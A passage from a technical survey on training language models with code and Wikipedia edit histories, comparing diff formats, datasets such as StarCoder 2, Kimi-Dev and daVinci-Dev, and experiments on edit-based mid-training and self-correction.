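 def page_count(items, per_page):
-    return items // per_page + 1
+    return max(1, (items + per_page - 1) // per_page)
 
 def first_item(page, per_page):
     return (page - 1) * per_page
```

The line with the `@@` signs shows that the excerpt starts at line 2 and is seven lines long in both versions. A model that writes a diff from top to bottom has to write these lengths before any of the code they describe.

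Without a loss mask, the model learns to output the unchanged lines, the deleted line and the added line in turn. What it learns from the deleted line depends on the preceding text. If the original file precedes the diff, the model can copy the line, and the hard part is choosing which line to remove. If the diff stands alone, the model has to generate the faulty line, so it is in effect trained to write the bug. The minus sign at least lets it distinguish such lines from code that programmers kept.

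**A search-and-replace block** drops the line numbers:

```
File: paging.py
Search:
    return items // per_page + 1
Replace:
    return max(1, (items + per_page - 1) // per_page)
```

An edit can be written as a search text and its replacement, and a program finds the first in the file and puts the second in its place. Many coding assistants edit files this way, so the format resembles what the model will later have to write. The search text has to match the file exactly, including indentation, so the deleted line becomes part of the answer. Even if a builder masks the bug report and the original file, the model still learns to output the old code before the new.

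**A pull request with its issue and review** also shows how the fix came about. An issue is a problem report or suggestion that someone files with a project.

```
ISSUE: Blank page at the end of search results
With 20 results and 10 per page, the selector offers an empty page 3.

PULL REQUEST: Correct the number of pages
Fixes the issue above.

COMMIT 1: Round up instead of always adding one
-    return items // per_page + 1
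+    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page

REVIEW OF THE ADDED LINE
With no results this returns 0. The selector needs at least one page.

COMMIT 2: Keep one page when there are no results
-    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
+    return max(1, (items + per_page - 1) // per_page)

OUTCOME: approved and merged
```

The first commit fixed one case but broke the empty search, for which the original code had returned 1. The other three formats don't show this. In this format, the model learns to predict the first attempt from the issue, the objection from the first attempt, and the final code from everything above it. It learns to output two deleted lines, including one that the same programmer had added shortly before.

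### StarCoder 2's pull requests

Lozhkov and colleagues assembled their pull requests from two archives. GHArchive records public events on GitHub, such as opening a pull request or commenting on one, and Software Heritage supplied the files. Neither archive included the diffs, so they generated them by comparing the files before and after each change. This produced about 300 million pull requests, 215 million of them closed, along with 15 TB of original code.

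The filters kept only pull requests that had been approved or merged. They removed requests that bots had opened or that only bots had discussed, requests without a permissive licence, and requests whose diffs could not be reconstructed. They also removed requests with titles under 10 characters, descriptions under 20 characters, or title words such as "dependencies" or "release", which tend to mark routine updates. Files that a request created or deleted were left out as well, so the training data from pull requests contained only edits to existing files.

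The researchers then sampled the remaining requests to keep large projects from dominating. If a repository had only one request left, they kept it with a probability of 0.8. The probability fell steadily to 0.1 for repositories with 1,000 requests, and larger repositories contributed only 100 each. After filtering and sampling, 3.7 million requests of up to a million characters each remained. A limit of 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, reduced them to 3.3 million, about 1.1% of the original collection. The totals don't show how many requests each filter removed, so we can't tell from them how many of the missing requests were rejected changes.

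The layout had to suit a model that could take in only about 4,000 tokens at a time during its main training. Each document starts with the title, the description and the original code. A file appears in full with a probability of 0.2. Otherwise, only the passages that change appear, with up to 32 lines on either side. The changes follow as diff hunks, the separate pieces of a diff, with a random number of unchanged lines, from 3 to 10, before and after each. Short hunks let the model see the old line, the new line and the lines around them even when the whole request doesn't fit.

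When a contributor responds to a review with a new commit, the document includes the comments and then a new diff, which compares the new code with the original rather than with the previous attempt. In the bug-fix example, the hunk after the review would again delete `items // per_page + 1` and add the line with `max`. The first attempt would appear further up as an added line, but never as a deleted one. A model would have to compare the two hunks to work out that the second version improves on the first.

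Longer contexts have since made the space problem less severe. *GLM-4.5* describes filtering issues, pull requests and commits with a model, joining related ones into one document, and training on up to 32,000 tokens at a time. The commits are in a "diff-like format".

### Kimi-Dev's merged patches and commit sequences

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned pull requests into two kinds of text for mid-training a 72-billion-parameter coding model at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They collected merged pull requests from repositories with at least five stars and saved each project's state before the first change.

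For the first kind, about 50 billion tokens, the researchers combined all the commits in a request into a single patch of search-and-replace blocks. The prompt contains the issue, or the request's title if there is no issue, and the contents of the relevant files. A loss mask covers the prompt, so the model learns to output only the answer. In a companion task, the prompt lists the project's files and the answer names those that need editing. The researchers limited these examples to at most three Python files and five blocks per request.

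If a request had a linked issue, the researchers placed that issue's discussion at the start of the answer. The model therefore learns to write what people said about the problem before it writes the fix, which the researchers hoped would improve its reasoning about edits.

The second kind, about 20 billion tokens, keeps the commits separate and in order, with each message before the change it describes. In the bug-fix example, the merged patch would go straight from the original line to the final one, while the commit sequence would include the first attempt and its deletion. The rules for this format mention commit messages and code but no review comments, so any explanation of what was wrong with the first attempt would have to be in the second commit message.

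A merged patch often combines several steps. Donato and colleagues collected 13,339 pull requests for testing coding models. These contained 46,334 commits, about 3.5 per request. The dataset keeps both the sequence of commits and the overall change. Even the sequence may not show the work as it happened, because programmers can combine or rewrite commits before sharing them.

Yang and colleagues also invented part of the missing process by rewriting some of the commit sequences as the steps of a simulated assistant, with each commit message as its reasoning and each change as its action. Because commits do not record which files a programmer opened but left unchanged, the researchers had the assistant open wrong files and inserted remarks such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file." This produced about 10 billion tokens, and model-written reasoning about which files to edit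 added another 10 billion. All of this synthetic text counted four times in training, so it made up more than half of the roughly 150 billion tokens used in mid-training.

### daVinci-Dev's rebuilt workflows

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that a finished change shows which files a programmer edited but not how the programmer found them. It tries to reconstruct the order in which someone might have worked on each merged pull request, from reading the issue to finding the files, reading them and then editing them. It does this for 4 million pull requests from the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and 6 million from about 740,000 Python repositories.

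Each document contains the issue, if there is one, the pull request's description, the full contents of the relevant files and then the edits in order. The developers took the file contents from just before the first commit, because the starting point in GitHub's records can differ from the code the contributor saw. The general part of the data presents changes as diffs and includes comments and reviews, while the Python part uses search-and-replace blocks.

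The order is realistic, but part of the content comes from hindsight, because a program identified the relevant files by checking which ones the request had changed. A document therefore never includes a file that the programmer read and rightly left unchanged, and the search for the right place always succeeds on the first try.

The explanations are also partly written after the fact. Many commit messages are just a word like "fix" or "update", so the developers had a language model, Qwen3-235B, rewrite them. They prompted it for "clarity and educational value" and gave it the original message, the diff and a summary of the whole request, which the same model had written from the finished changes. In the bug-fix example, the model would have had information about the second commit when it rewrote the message for the first.

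In one published example, the model-written summary makes the edit easy to predict. The example comes from Waitress, a Python web server that wrongly stripped certain characters from the data it received. The fix deletes one line, and the summary, which comes before the edit in the training document, already mentions that the call to `.strip()` is removed.

Writing the summary is the harder task, and the model has to learn it too, because the developers used no loss mask in mid-training. The model learns to output the issue, the old files, the summary, the deleted lines and the new lines. It can mostly copy the deleted lines, since the full file comes first. But it has to predict the old file, including the bug, from only the issue and the description, and no minus sign marks the faulty line.

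The table compares the datasets. Judging by their reports, Lozhkov and colleagues appear to have trained on everything in their documents, and Yang and colleagues on everything in their commit sequences, but neither group directly discusses masking in these cases.

| Dataset | Size | How it presents changes | Is the first, faulty attempt in the example a deleted line? | Are deleted lines learned as output? |
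|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 2 | 3.3 million requests, 19.5 billion tokens | Diff hunks, always against the original code | No, it appears only as an added line | Presumably |
| Kimi-Dev, merged patches | About 50 billion tokens | One set of search-and-replace blocks | No, it is missing | Yes, in the search text |
| Kimi-Dev, commit sequences | About 20 billion tokens | Messages and changes in order | Yes | Presumably |
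| daVinci-Dev, general | 4 million requests, 26.7 billion tokens | Diffs in order, with reviews | Yes | Yes |
| daVinci-Dev, Python | 6 million requests, 41.9 billion tokens | Search-and-replace blocks in order | Yes | Yes |

### What selection removes

All of these datasets favour changes that were accepted. The StarCoder 2 dataset includes only changes that were approved or merged, and the other two include only merged changes. Yang and colleagues discarded requests that were still under review or that contributors had abandoned or replaced with newer ones.

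Dataset builders have good reason to favor merged changes, because at least one person responsible for the project has approved them. An unmerged change may have failed for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as the contributor losing interest or someone else's fix arriving a day earlier. A builder who wanted to use unmerged changes as examples of bad code would first have to separate out these cases.

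The filtering leaves very few cases in which the right decision was to leave the code alone. Suppose the reviewer of the page-count fix had answered that the blank last page was intentional, because the site shows an advertisement there, and had closed the request. The report, the plausible patch and the reason against it would all have disappeared from the data. Almost every proposal that remains is eventually accepted, sometimes after changes. StarCoder 2's layout has a field at the end of a closed request for whether it was merged, but after the filtering that field can't have varied much, so a model could learn little from it.

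A merge is also weak evidence that a change was correct. If an accepted patch introduces a security flaw, it stays in the data as an example of a successful edit. The later repair may appear under a separate request in another document, possibly with nothing to link it to the original patch, just as two crawls of the same Wikipedia article are not linked.

In the Python part of daVinci-Dev's data, a pull request could change only one to five Python files, apart from documentation. Of 13 million pull requests, 6 million met the content criteria. Large redesigns, which can involve dozens of files and long arguments, are mostly missing, as is work in small projects without stars.

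Wikipedia's records have the opposite bias, because most edits appear immediately and other editors undo the ones they reject. The full history therefore keeps failed changes alongside successful ones, often with a summary of why they were undone. A dataset builder could pair each version with the next and add the edit summary, much as others have done with commits. Finding the discussion behind an edit would be harder than on GitHub, where the issue, the changes and the review are often linked. A wiki's talk page is separate from the article, and editors don't have to mention it when they make a change.

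For code, rejected proposals are becoming easier to study. Donato and colleagues describe AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests that AI agents wrote for about 61,000 repositories. It includes the outcome of each review and whether the request was merged. Its creators collected it to study how people receive such contributions, but it also contains the refusals that the training datasets leave out. A model trained on it would learn from how people reject AI-written code, which may differ from how they reject each other's.

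## What do models gain from training on edits?

Models trained on edits get better at tasks that closely resemble those edits, such as applying a series of changes to a file. The gains are smaller for harder work, such as fixing reported bugs in real software, and can disappear once the model is also trained on good demonstrations of that work. Nearly all the evidence concerns code.

A clean test would train one copy of a model on edits and another on the same files in their finished form, using the same number of tokens and the same later tuning for both. Without these controls, a higher score may come from the extra code, the extra training or the later tuning. One of the experiments below comes close to this test, but none matches it exactly.

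### PEER and Wikipedia's edit summaries

The most thorough experiment on prose still seems to be *PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, most of them at Meta, took nearly 7 million edits from English Wikipedia's full history. They paired the old and new paragraphs with the edit summary and up to three background documents, such as sources that the article cites. They then trained four models, each of which supplies a different part of the record. For the Ostrell Bridge, these would work as follows:

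- PEER-Edit receives the paragraph with 1931 and a passage from the road register. It writes a plan, such as "correct the opening year", and then the new paragraph. A user can also supply the plan.
- PEER-Undo receives the new paragraph and the passage, and writes a plan and the old paragraph.
- PEER-Explain receives both paragraphs and the passage, and explains the change.
- PEER-Document receives both paragraphs and the plan, and writes a background document that could have supported the change.

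The last three mainly produce more training data for PEER-Edit. PEER-Undo can invent an earlier version of a text that has no edit history. PEER-Explain can replace a poor edit summary by proposing several explanations $e^1, \dots, e^k$ of a real edit. The researchers kept the one that made the edit easiest to predict:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{e^j} \; p(x_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{old}}, D, e^j)$$

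$D$ stands for the background documents, and PEER-Edit computes the probability. An explanation that spelled out the new wording would always score highest, so the researchers made the model avoid words from the edit in 80% of cases. daVinci-Dev's model-written summaries had no such restriction, which is why the summary for Waitress mentions the deleted call.

On 4,000 Wikipedia edits kept out of training, PEER-Edit reproduced the editor's new text exactly in 23.1% of cases. The score was 18.0% for a version trained and tested without edit summaries, 19.8% for one without documents, and 13.5% for one with neither. All the versions learned from the same edits, so the comparison isolates the value of the summaries and documents. But part of that value is information about the test case, because each test edit came with its real summary.

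The skill partly carried over to sites whose edit histories the model had never seen. On news articles from Wikinews, the score for matching the editor's changes was 10.8% without the edit summary and 21.3% with it. On gardening questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the score was 4.4% even with the summary. Further training on edits that PEER-Undo had generated for such sites raised it to 8.1%.

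Schick and colleagues also compared PEER with models that started from the same base model, T5, but learned from written instructions for many tasks instead of from edits. The measure was SARI, which scores the words a model adds, deletes and keeps. PEER averaged 42.0 over six editing tasks, and the best of the other T5 models averaged 24.1. The individual tasks show where the lead came from:

| Task | Text left unchanged | Best other T5 model on this task | PEER, 3 billion parameters |
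|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting learners' grammar | 26.7 | 42.9 | 54.8 |
| Simplifying sentences | 20.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Improving fluency, coherence and clarity | 30.5 | 36.2 | 36.5 |
| Removing biased wording (Wikipedia) | 31.9 | 30.3 | 56.4 |
| Updating an article from documents (Wikipedia) | 29.8 | 16.1 | 39.4 |
| Inserting a sentence from documents (Wikipedia) | 33.6 | 6.1 | 35.2 |

Nearly four-fifths of PEER's average lead comes from the three Wikipedia tasks. It was barely ahead on two of the other three. In the last two rows, the other models did worse than a program that changes nothing, so PEER's lead there reflects their difficulty with reference documents as much as the value of edit data. PEER did beat InstructGPT, a much larger model (175 billion parameters) tuned on human-written answers, which averaged 39.4.

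The models also failed at tasks that were rare in their training data. Few of the usable Wikipedia edits add a quotation from a source, and PEER scored zero when the researchers asked it to add one. After they used PEER-Document to write 8,739 source documents for edits that add quotations, PEER could add some. PEER also could not learn from rejected edits, because the researchers had removed every edit that someone later reverted. Wikipedia's history includes these failed edits, which is its main advantage over merged pull requests as training data.

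No experiment of similar breadth on prose edits seems to have followed. Edisum (2024), by Marija Šakota and colleagues, later took up the same task as PEER-Explain. Many Wikipedia edit summaries are missing or incomplete, so Edisum tuned a small model to suggest one from the diff, using a mixture of human-written and model-written summaries. Its summaries were about as good as those of human editors. Even without this training, large commercial models did better than the editors, while the open models tested did poorly. Explaining a visible change therefore doesn't seem to require special training on edits, at least for a strong enough model. Giving the reason for a change is harder when the reason isn't in the diff. From the bridge diff alone, a model could report that the year changed, but it would have no information about the plaque or the road register.

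### OctoPack and the format of a commit

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the early landmark for code, treats a commit message as an instruction and the change as the answer. The researchers collected 4 terabytes of commits that each changed a single file, and selected 2 gigabytes whose messages read like commands. They then created OctoCoder by tuning StarCoder, an open model with 16 billion parameters, on 5,000 of these commits and 8,587 chat dialogues.

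OctoPack tested how well models repair code, using 164 short functions in six programming languages, each with a bug planted by hand. The model received the faulty function and some tests, and had to fix the function. StarCoder fixed 13.4% of the bugs on average, and OctoCoder fixed 27.0%. GPT-4, then the strongest model, fixed 47.8%.

The researchers also tuned StarCoder on the dialogues alone, and on the dialogues with other code instructions instead of commits. These versions were clearly worse at repairing Python functions, but about as good at writing new ones. Because the samples of code instructions were all about the same size, this is good evidence that models learn something specific to repair from commits. About a fifth of the selected Python commits were bug fixes.

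However, StarCoder had already seen commits in pretraining, laid out as the old code, the message and then the new code. When Muennighoff and colleagues presented the faulty functions in that layout, the untuned model scored 30.5%, more than OctoCoder. StarCoder could evidently repair these functions before tuning, and the 5,000 commits mainly taught it to do so in response to an ordinary request. This makes pretraining on commits look more important, but doesn't isolate its effect, because no StarCoder was trained without them. The researchers also pretrained a new and much smaller model, SantaCoderPack, on commits in the six test languages, and it scored only 3.3%.

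Developers later moved from training models on single-file commits to training them on whole pull requests, as with StarCoder 2, and on tasks where the model has to find the faulty file itself. The original commit collection was still used in 2026.

### Pull requests and real bug reports

The usual test for this later work is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from real GitHub projects. A model gets a report and the project's files, and its fix counts as correct if the project's tests pass. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes. These flaws make absolute scores less trustworthy, but comparisons between two versions of one model are still useful because the flaws affect both.

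Kimi-Dev scored 60.4%, its best-known result, by writing 40 candidate fixes and 40 tests for each problem and using a program to pick the fix that did best on the tests. With one fix and one test, it scored 48.0%. The model had also been trained on worked examples of reasoning and with reinforcement learning, so neither score shows how much the roughly 150 billion tokens of mid-training contributed.

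Two other experiments by Yang and colleagues are more informative. In one, they stopped mid-training after about 50, 100 or 150 billion tokens and tuned each version on the same 2,000 examples. The versions with more mid-training scored higher. The tuning can't explain this, since it was the same for each version, but the extra tokens alone might. Over half of the mid-training mixture was also synthetic text rather than recorded edits.

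The other experiment measured how quickly different versions of the model learned to work as an agent, a program that searches files, edits them and runs tests over many steps. The original base model did best after about 400 million tokens of demonstrations. The finished Kimi-Dev matched that result after about 8 million. The version with only mid-training quickly caught up with the later versions once it had seen 200 demonstrations. Mid-training therefore seems to account for most of the faster learning, but the experiment can't separate the effect of its edits from that of its synthetic text.

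*daVinci-Dev* comes closer to measuring the value of pull requests. The developers started from the same 72-billion-parameter base model as Kimi-Dev and from a related 32-billion-parameter model. They trained both models on the rebuilt pull requests and, in some runs, also on agent traces, which are records of an agent's commands, edits and results. Another model, GLM-4.6, produced about 74,000 of these traces on real projects with working tests, and three-quarters of the traces recorded failed attempts.

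Every model in the next table then learned from one of two sets of demonstrations. The weaker set is a public collection of 0.11 billion tokens, made mostly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stronger set is about 0.7 billion tokens of GLM-4.6's successful traces. The scores are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, averaged over four runs.

| Mid-training | Weaker set, 32B | Weaker set, 72B | Stronger set, 32B | Stronger set, 72B |
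|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 38.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests, 41.9 billion tokens | not tested | not tested | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| All pull requests, 68.6 billion tokens | 39.5 | 46.4 | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| Python pull requests and agent traces, 46.4 billion tokens | not tested | not tested | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| All pull requests and agent traces, 73.1 billion tokens | not tested | not tested | 56.1 | 58.5 |

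The pull requests added 4.7 points to the smaller model's score and 8.4 to the larger one's when the demonstrations were weaker, but only 1.1 and 1.6 when they were stronger. With no pull requests in mid-training, switching to the stronger demonstrations raised the larger model's score from 38.0% to 56.6%. As far as this benchmark can measure, models can apparently also learn much of what they gain from pull requests from a small number of good demonstrations.

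Almost 42 billion tokens of Python pull requests made no difference after training on the stronger demonstrations, even though they were chosen to match a benchmark of Python problems. A gain appeared only when the developers trained on the general collection before the Python one. The general collection covers many languages, includes comments and reviews, and adds 26.7 billion tokens. Any of these could explain the gain, because no run changed only one of them.

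Pull requests helped more when the models weren't trained on demonstrations afterwards. Models trained only on agent traces solved 43.7% and 47.1% of the problems, and adding the Python pull requests raised this to 49.9% and 54.8%. But the mixture with pull requests was ten times as large. A third run, with 42 billion tokens of ordinary Python files in place of the pull requests, would have shown whether the edits mattered or any Python code would have helped as much.

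### The Nemotron recipe

A larger study from October 2026, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, makes it easier to separate records of human work from agent traces. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues mid-trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Their main mixture was 41% pull requests, 20% whole code repositories, 10% agent traces and 3% other edit data. Most of the rest was text from earlier stages of training.

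In an early experiment, they trained the smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on 100 billion tokens with and without the agent traces. They then tuned both versions, and a third that skipped this mid-training, on the same 100 billion tokens of agent demonstrations. The last column of the table shows the average SWE-bench Verified score over six harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands.

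| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Verified, average of six harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 | 48.1 |
| Without agent traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 | 49.9 |
| With agent traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 | 59.8 |

Without the traces, mid-training raised the two SWE-bench scores by about a point and lowered the Terminal-Bench score, which measures work on a computer's command line. After a shorter round of tuning, this version was slightly worse than the baseline on all three. Singhal and colleagues trained each version only once, so they warn that differences of one or two points may be chance. The records of human work therefore had little measurable effect on their own, even though the model had 100 billion more tokens of training than the baseline. The version with traces did clearly better, especially with harnesses other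 than the standard test's.

Edits may still be useful. The version without traces also contained repositories, logs and older text, and no run removed only the pull requests. The traces may work partly because the model has already learned a lot about the projects from the other data. The researchers kept the share of traces small because they feared that a mixture full of them would act like a very long round of tuning and leave less for reinforcement learning to improve.

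A smaller experiment in the same study comes closest to a clean test of edit data. The researchers trained two copies of the Lightning model on 10 billion tokens each. Edit data made up half of one copy's training mixture and none of the other's. Some of the edit data showed the files in a pull request before and after the change. The rest showed single files from the starting version through each commit to the final version.

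They then gave each model the complete commit history of a file and asked for the file's final text. The 198 cases came from a benchmark called LoCoDiff, whose repositories they had removed from the training data. The model trained without edit data got 1.3% of the files exactly right, and the model trained with it got 29.8%. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens and neither was tuned afterward, so the edit data must have caused the difference. This fits what the loss formula suggests about versions that share a context.

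The test is nearly identical to part of the training material, though, and it measures how well a model tracks changes more than how well it understands the reasons for them. A model can replay the fixes to the page-count function without knowing why the reviewer objected to the first one. The researchers don't report how well these two copies fix bugs. They found that LoCoDiff scores were a poor guide to how well a model would do after tuning.

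With the full mixture and 500 billion tokens, the Lightning model's score rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 55.8% to 62.8% on the multilingual version. The larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a harder test with long tasks written from scratch, but fell by one or two points on two other benchmarks. All these runs included agent traces, so they don't isolate the effect of edits.

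Mid-training can also make a model worse at some tasks. The learning rate determines how strongly each batch of text changes the model. At the rate chosen for the Lightning model, the score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 79.7% to 61.7% after 100 billion tokens. At a fifth of that rate, the score fell by only a point, but the gains in agent work were also smaller.

### Do diffs leave out the important part?

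*daVinci-Dev* offers an explanation for the modest effect of ordinary commits. An agent starts with a problem report and a project that may contain thousands of files, and it must find the relevant ones before changing anything. A commit does not record that search, what else the programmer read, or which test result led them to revise the first attempt. A model trained on commits therefore practises writing the fix with the relevant files already found, which is rarely the case at the start of a real task.

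The paper also criticises training on the steps separately, as Kimi-Dev does with finding the files and editing them, because in real work what the agent finds in one step determines the next. It proposes training on pull requests rebuilt as a single sequence from report to fix, and on agent traces with real test results.

If the argument is right, the rebuilt sequences should work better than separate steps. After the weaker demonstrations, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% with daVinci-Dev's pull requests and about 46.0% with Kimi-Dev's mid-training, which used more than twice as many tokens. That is a real saving in tokens, but the two collections differ in much more than order. They come from different projects and languages, and Kimi-Dev's includes a lot of synthetic text. The 46.0% is also approximate, because daVinci-Dev's developers read it off a graph in the Kimi-Dev paper.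 The Python pull requests present the whole sequence in the recommended order, yet they added nothing after strong demonstrations. One reason may be that the search they show is reconstructed and has no wrong turns.

If the argument is right, real traces should also improve a model more per token than records of finished changes. The Nemotron experiment strongly supports this, since a tenth of the mixture accounted for most of the gain. In daVinci-Dev's tests, adding traces to the full set of pull requests raised the smaller model's score by 2.0 points, but the larger model's by only 0.3.

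But agent traces differ from commits in more than the search. A capable model wrote them, so a weaker model that trains on them can pick up its habits generally. They use the same kinds of tools and commands as the evaluation. They also closely resemble the demonstrations that follow in training, and in daVinci-Dev's case the successful traces are the same text. The search missing from commits may well matter, but these experiments would probably have had similar results even if it didn't. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would cut the search steps out of the traces and keep the edits and test results.

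In most runs of the Nemotron study, the researchers masked tool outputs, such as file contents and error messages, so the model wasn't trained to write them. When they removed this mask, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 37.8% to 27.5%. The agent's choices seem to have been the useful part to learn to write, while the outputs worked better as context. If that holds more widely, commits leave out the programmer's choices, which are the more useful part and, unlike the files, can't be recovered from the archive.

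### Commits for predicting the next edit

When a programmer renames a variable in one line, a code editor can suggest the matching change a few lines further down. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for this at ByteDance. Most language models write from left to right and have to repeat all the unchanged code. This model processes the existing tokens together and marks which to keep, delete or replace, and where to insert new ones. It then fills the gaps and repeats the process until nothing changes.

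The training began with 87 billion tokens of commits in six programming languages, taken from the OctoPack collection. The next stage used 30 million examples of next edits, and the last used reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the model after each stage and compared it with the company's previous left-to-right model:

| Model | Correct edit when one was due (122 cases) | Left the code alone when it should (278 cases) | Undid the user's latest change (200 cases) |
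|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 45.9% | 91.7% | 9.0% |
| After commits only | 41.8% | 89.2% | 7.0% |
| After next-edit examples | 49.2% | 89.2% | 9.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 96.4% | 10.0% |

The model was already usable after the commit stage. It often left code alone at that point, which is somewhat surprising because every commit it had trained on changed something. Perhaps it learned to do this from the many tokens that each commit leaves untouched. Most of the later improvement in making edits came from the next-edit examples.

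Xu and colleagues didn't train a version without the commits, so we can't tell whether training on 87 billion tokens of commits was necessary before training on 30 million more relevant examples. Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't settle this, because the two differ in design, starting model and training data. In a user trial, programmers accepted about 24% of suggestions from each model. The new model typically responded in 71 milliseconds instead of 116 because of how it writes edits, regardless of what it learned from commits.

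### Why prose lags behind

For code, there is good evidence that edit data teaches models to follow a file through its changes, and fairly good evidence that commits help with small repairs. The evidence that edit data makes a well-tuned agent much better at solving real problems is weak. The experiments with the largest gains also added agent traces, synthetic text or tens of billions of tokens.

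For prose, even the weaker kinds of evidence are mostly missing. PEER is a 2022 model with 3 billion parameters, or 11 billion in its largest version, and its paper doesn't compare training on Wikipedia's edits with training on the same amount of finished Wikipedia text. No one seems to have published a prose version of the Nemotron experiment, which would train a current model on article histories and then test whether it can update an article, remove an error or reconcile two sources.

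Edits to prose are hard to score because prose has no equivalent of a project's tests. If two programmers fix the page-count function in different ways, tests can check both fixes. If an editor changes the bridge article to "It opened in 1932" and a model writes "It opened to traffic in March 1932", the model's version may be better, but an exact-match score counts it as a failure. SARI gives partial credit for shared words, but it still rewards matching one editor's wording over being right. PEER could therefore have made many good edits that its score of 23.1% doesn't reflect, and counting them would require reading the edits.

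## Do recorded corrections teach a model to correct itself?

Recorded corrections taught a model to correct itself in one well-controlled experiment, but the problems, mistakes and corrections were all artificial. Later experiments mostly taught ordinary models to predict corrections, or to attempt more of them, without making each attempt more likely to succeed. Nobody seems to have tested whether real edits from Wikipedia or code projects teach this skill, and the format of those edits lacks some of what the artificial data had.

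### Detection, repair and self-correction

Detection means recognising that a passage is wrong. Repair means replacing a faulty passage in a text that someone else supplies. Researchers use "self-correction" loosely, but here it means only that a model makes an error partway through an answer and fixes it, unprompted, before continuing.

A model given the Ostrell Bridge article and the county's road register detects the error if it flags 1931, and repairs it if it changes the year to 1932. It corrects itself if it writes "The bridge opened in 1931" and then continues "no, that was the ceremony, the road opened in 1932". PEER and the models trained on commits practise repair, because the request already implies that something needs changing.

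Success at one of these skills is weak evidence of success at the others. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fixed their reasoning once they were told exactly where the error was. It argues that restarting from the last correct step takes no more skill than answering in the first place, so the hard part is finding that step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) also attributes failed self-correction mostly to models not noticing errors as they write, but the four open models it tested solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located for them.

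Correction rates are also hard to compare between models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models such as GPT-3.5 fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to weak models making more shallow errors, which are easy to fix.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model corrected anything, either. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants an error in a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. The model can then fix the error, carry it through to a wrong answer, or reach the right answer without mentioning it. The paper calls the last outcome silent bypass. Several of the studies below score only the final answer, so they may count bypasses as corrections.

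### The mistakes that authors delete

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest a reason models rarely correct themselves while writing. Writers delete the mistakes they notice, so a published article almost never contains a wrong sentence followed immediately by the right one. A model trained on finished documents would have few examples of self-correction to learn from. This is a conjecture, and the researchers don't count such passages in real corpora. Transcribed speech and forum threads probably do contain them.

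Retry data would fill the gap, but it may not help. Without a loss mask, a model might learn to make the mistakes in the data. Training on correct solutions also seems a more direct way to teach a model to produce them.

### Ye and colleagues' experiment

To test this, Ye and colleagues had to be certain that the mistakes in their data were wrong and the corrections were right, so they used iGSM, a collection of program-generated, grade-school-style math problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studios. The arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 22, so the difficulty is finding an order in which the quantities can be computed. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

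The program knows all the dependencies, so it can insert this mistake at will. Before each line of a solution, with a probability called the retry rate, it names a quantity that can't be computed yet and adds a marker that means "go back". It may then insert another mistake in the same place with the same probability. Here is an invented example, with GO BACK standing for the marker:

```
PROBLEM
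Each shelf has 3 boxes. Each box has 2 more pens than
a shelf has boxes. How many pens does a shelf have?
```

SOLUTION
Define boxes per shelf as b; so b = 3.
Define pens per shelf as GO BACK.
Define pens per box as p; so p = b + 2 = 5.
Define pens per shelf as s; so s = b * p = 15.
```

The second line of the solution is a mistake because the number of pens per box is still unknown. At a retry rate of 0.5, a solution averages one such mistake per line.

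The researchers trained models from scratch on either error-free solutions or retry data, using the same number of tokens for both. Retry solutions are longer, so the models trained on them saw fewer problems. The tests included problems that needed more operations than any in training. In the medium set, training problems needed at most 15 operations and test problems needed up to 23. In the hard set, the limits were 21 and 32. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first number in each pair is for ordinary training, and the second is for training with the mistakes masked from the loss.

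| Retry rate | Medium set, 23 operations | Hard set, 32 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 / 78.5 | 86.9 / 88.6 | 93.3 / 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 87.9 | 94.9 / 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 / 87.8 | 91.7 / 92.9 | 96.2 / 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 / 94.8 | 93.9 / 96.2 | 97.5 / 97.7 |

More mistakes in training led to more correct answers, and masking them made almost no difference on average. Training on mistakes need not make a model write them, because each correct step can still be more probable than any single mistake. Suppose two next steps are correct and eight are mistakes. At a retry rate of 0.5, each correct step has a probability of 0.25 and each mistake about 0.06, if the mistakes are equally likely. A model that learns these probabilities exactly and writes the most probable step still writes a correct one. Models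 trained at a retry rate of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

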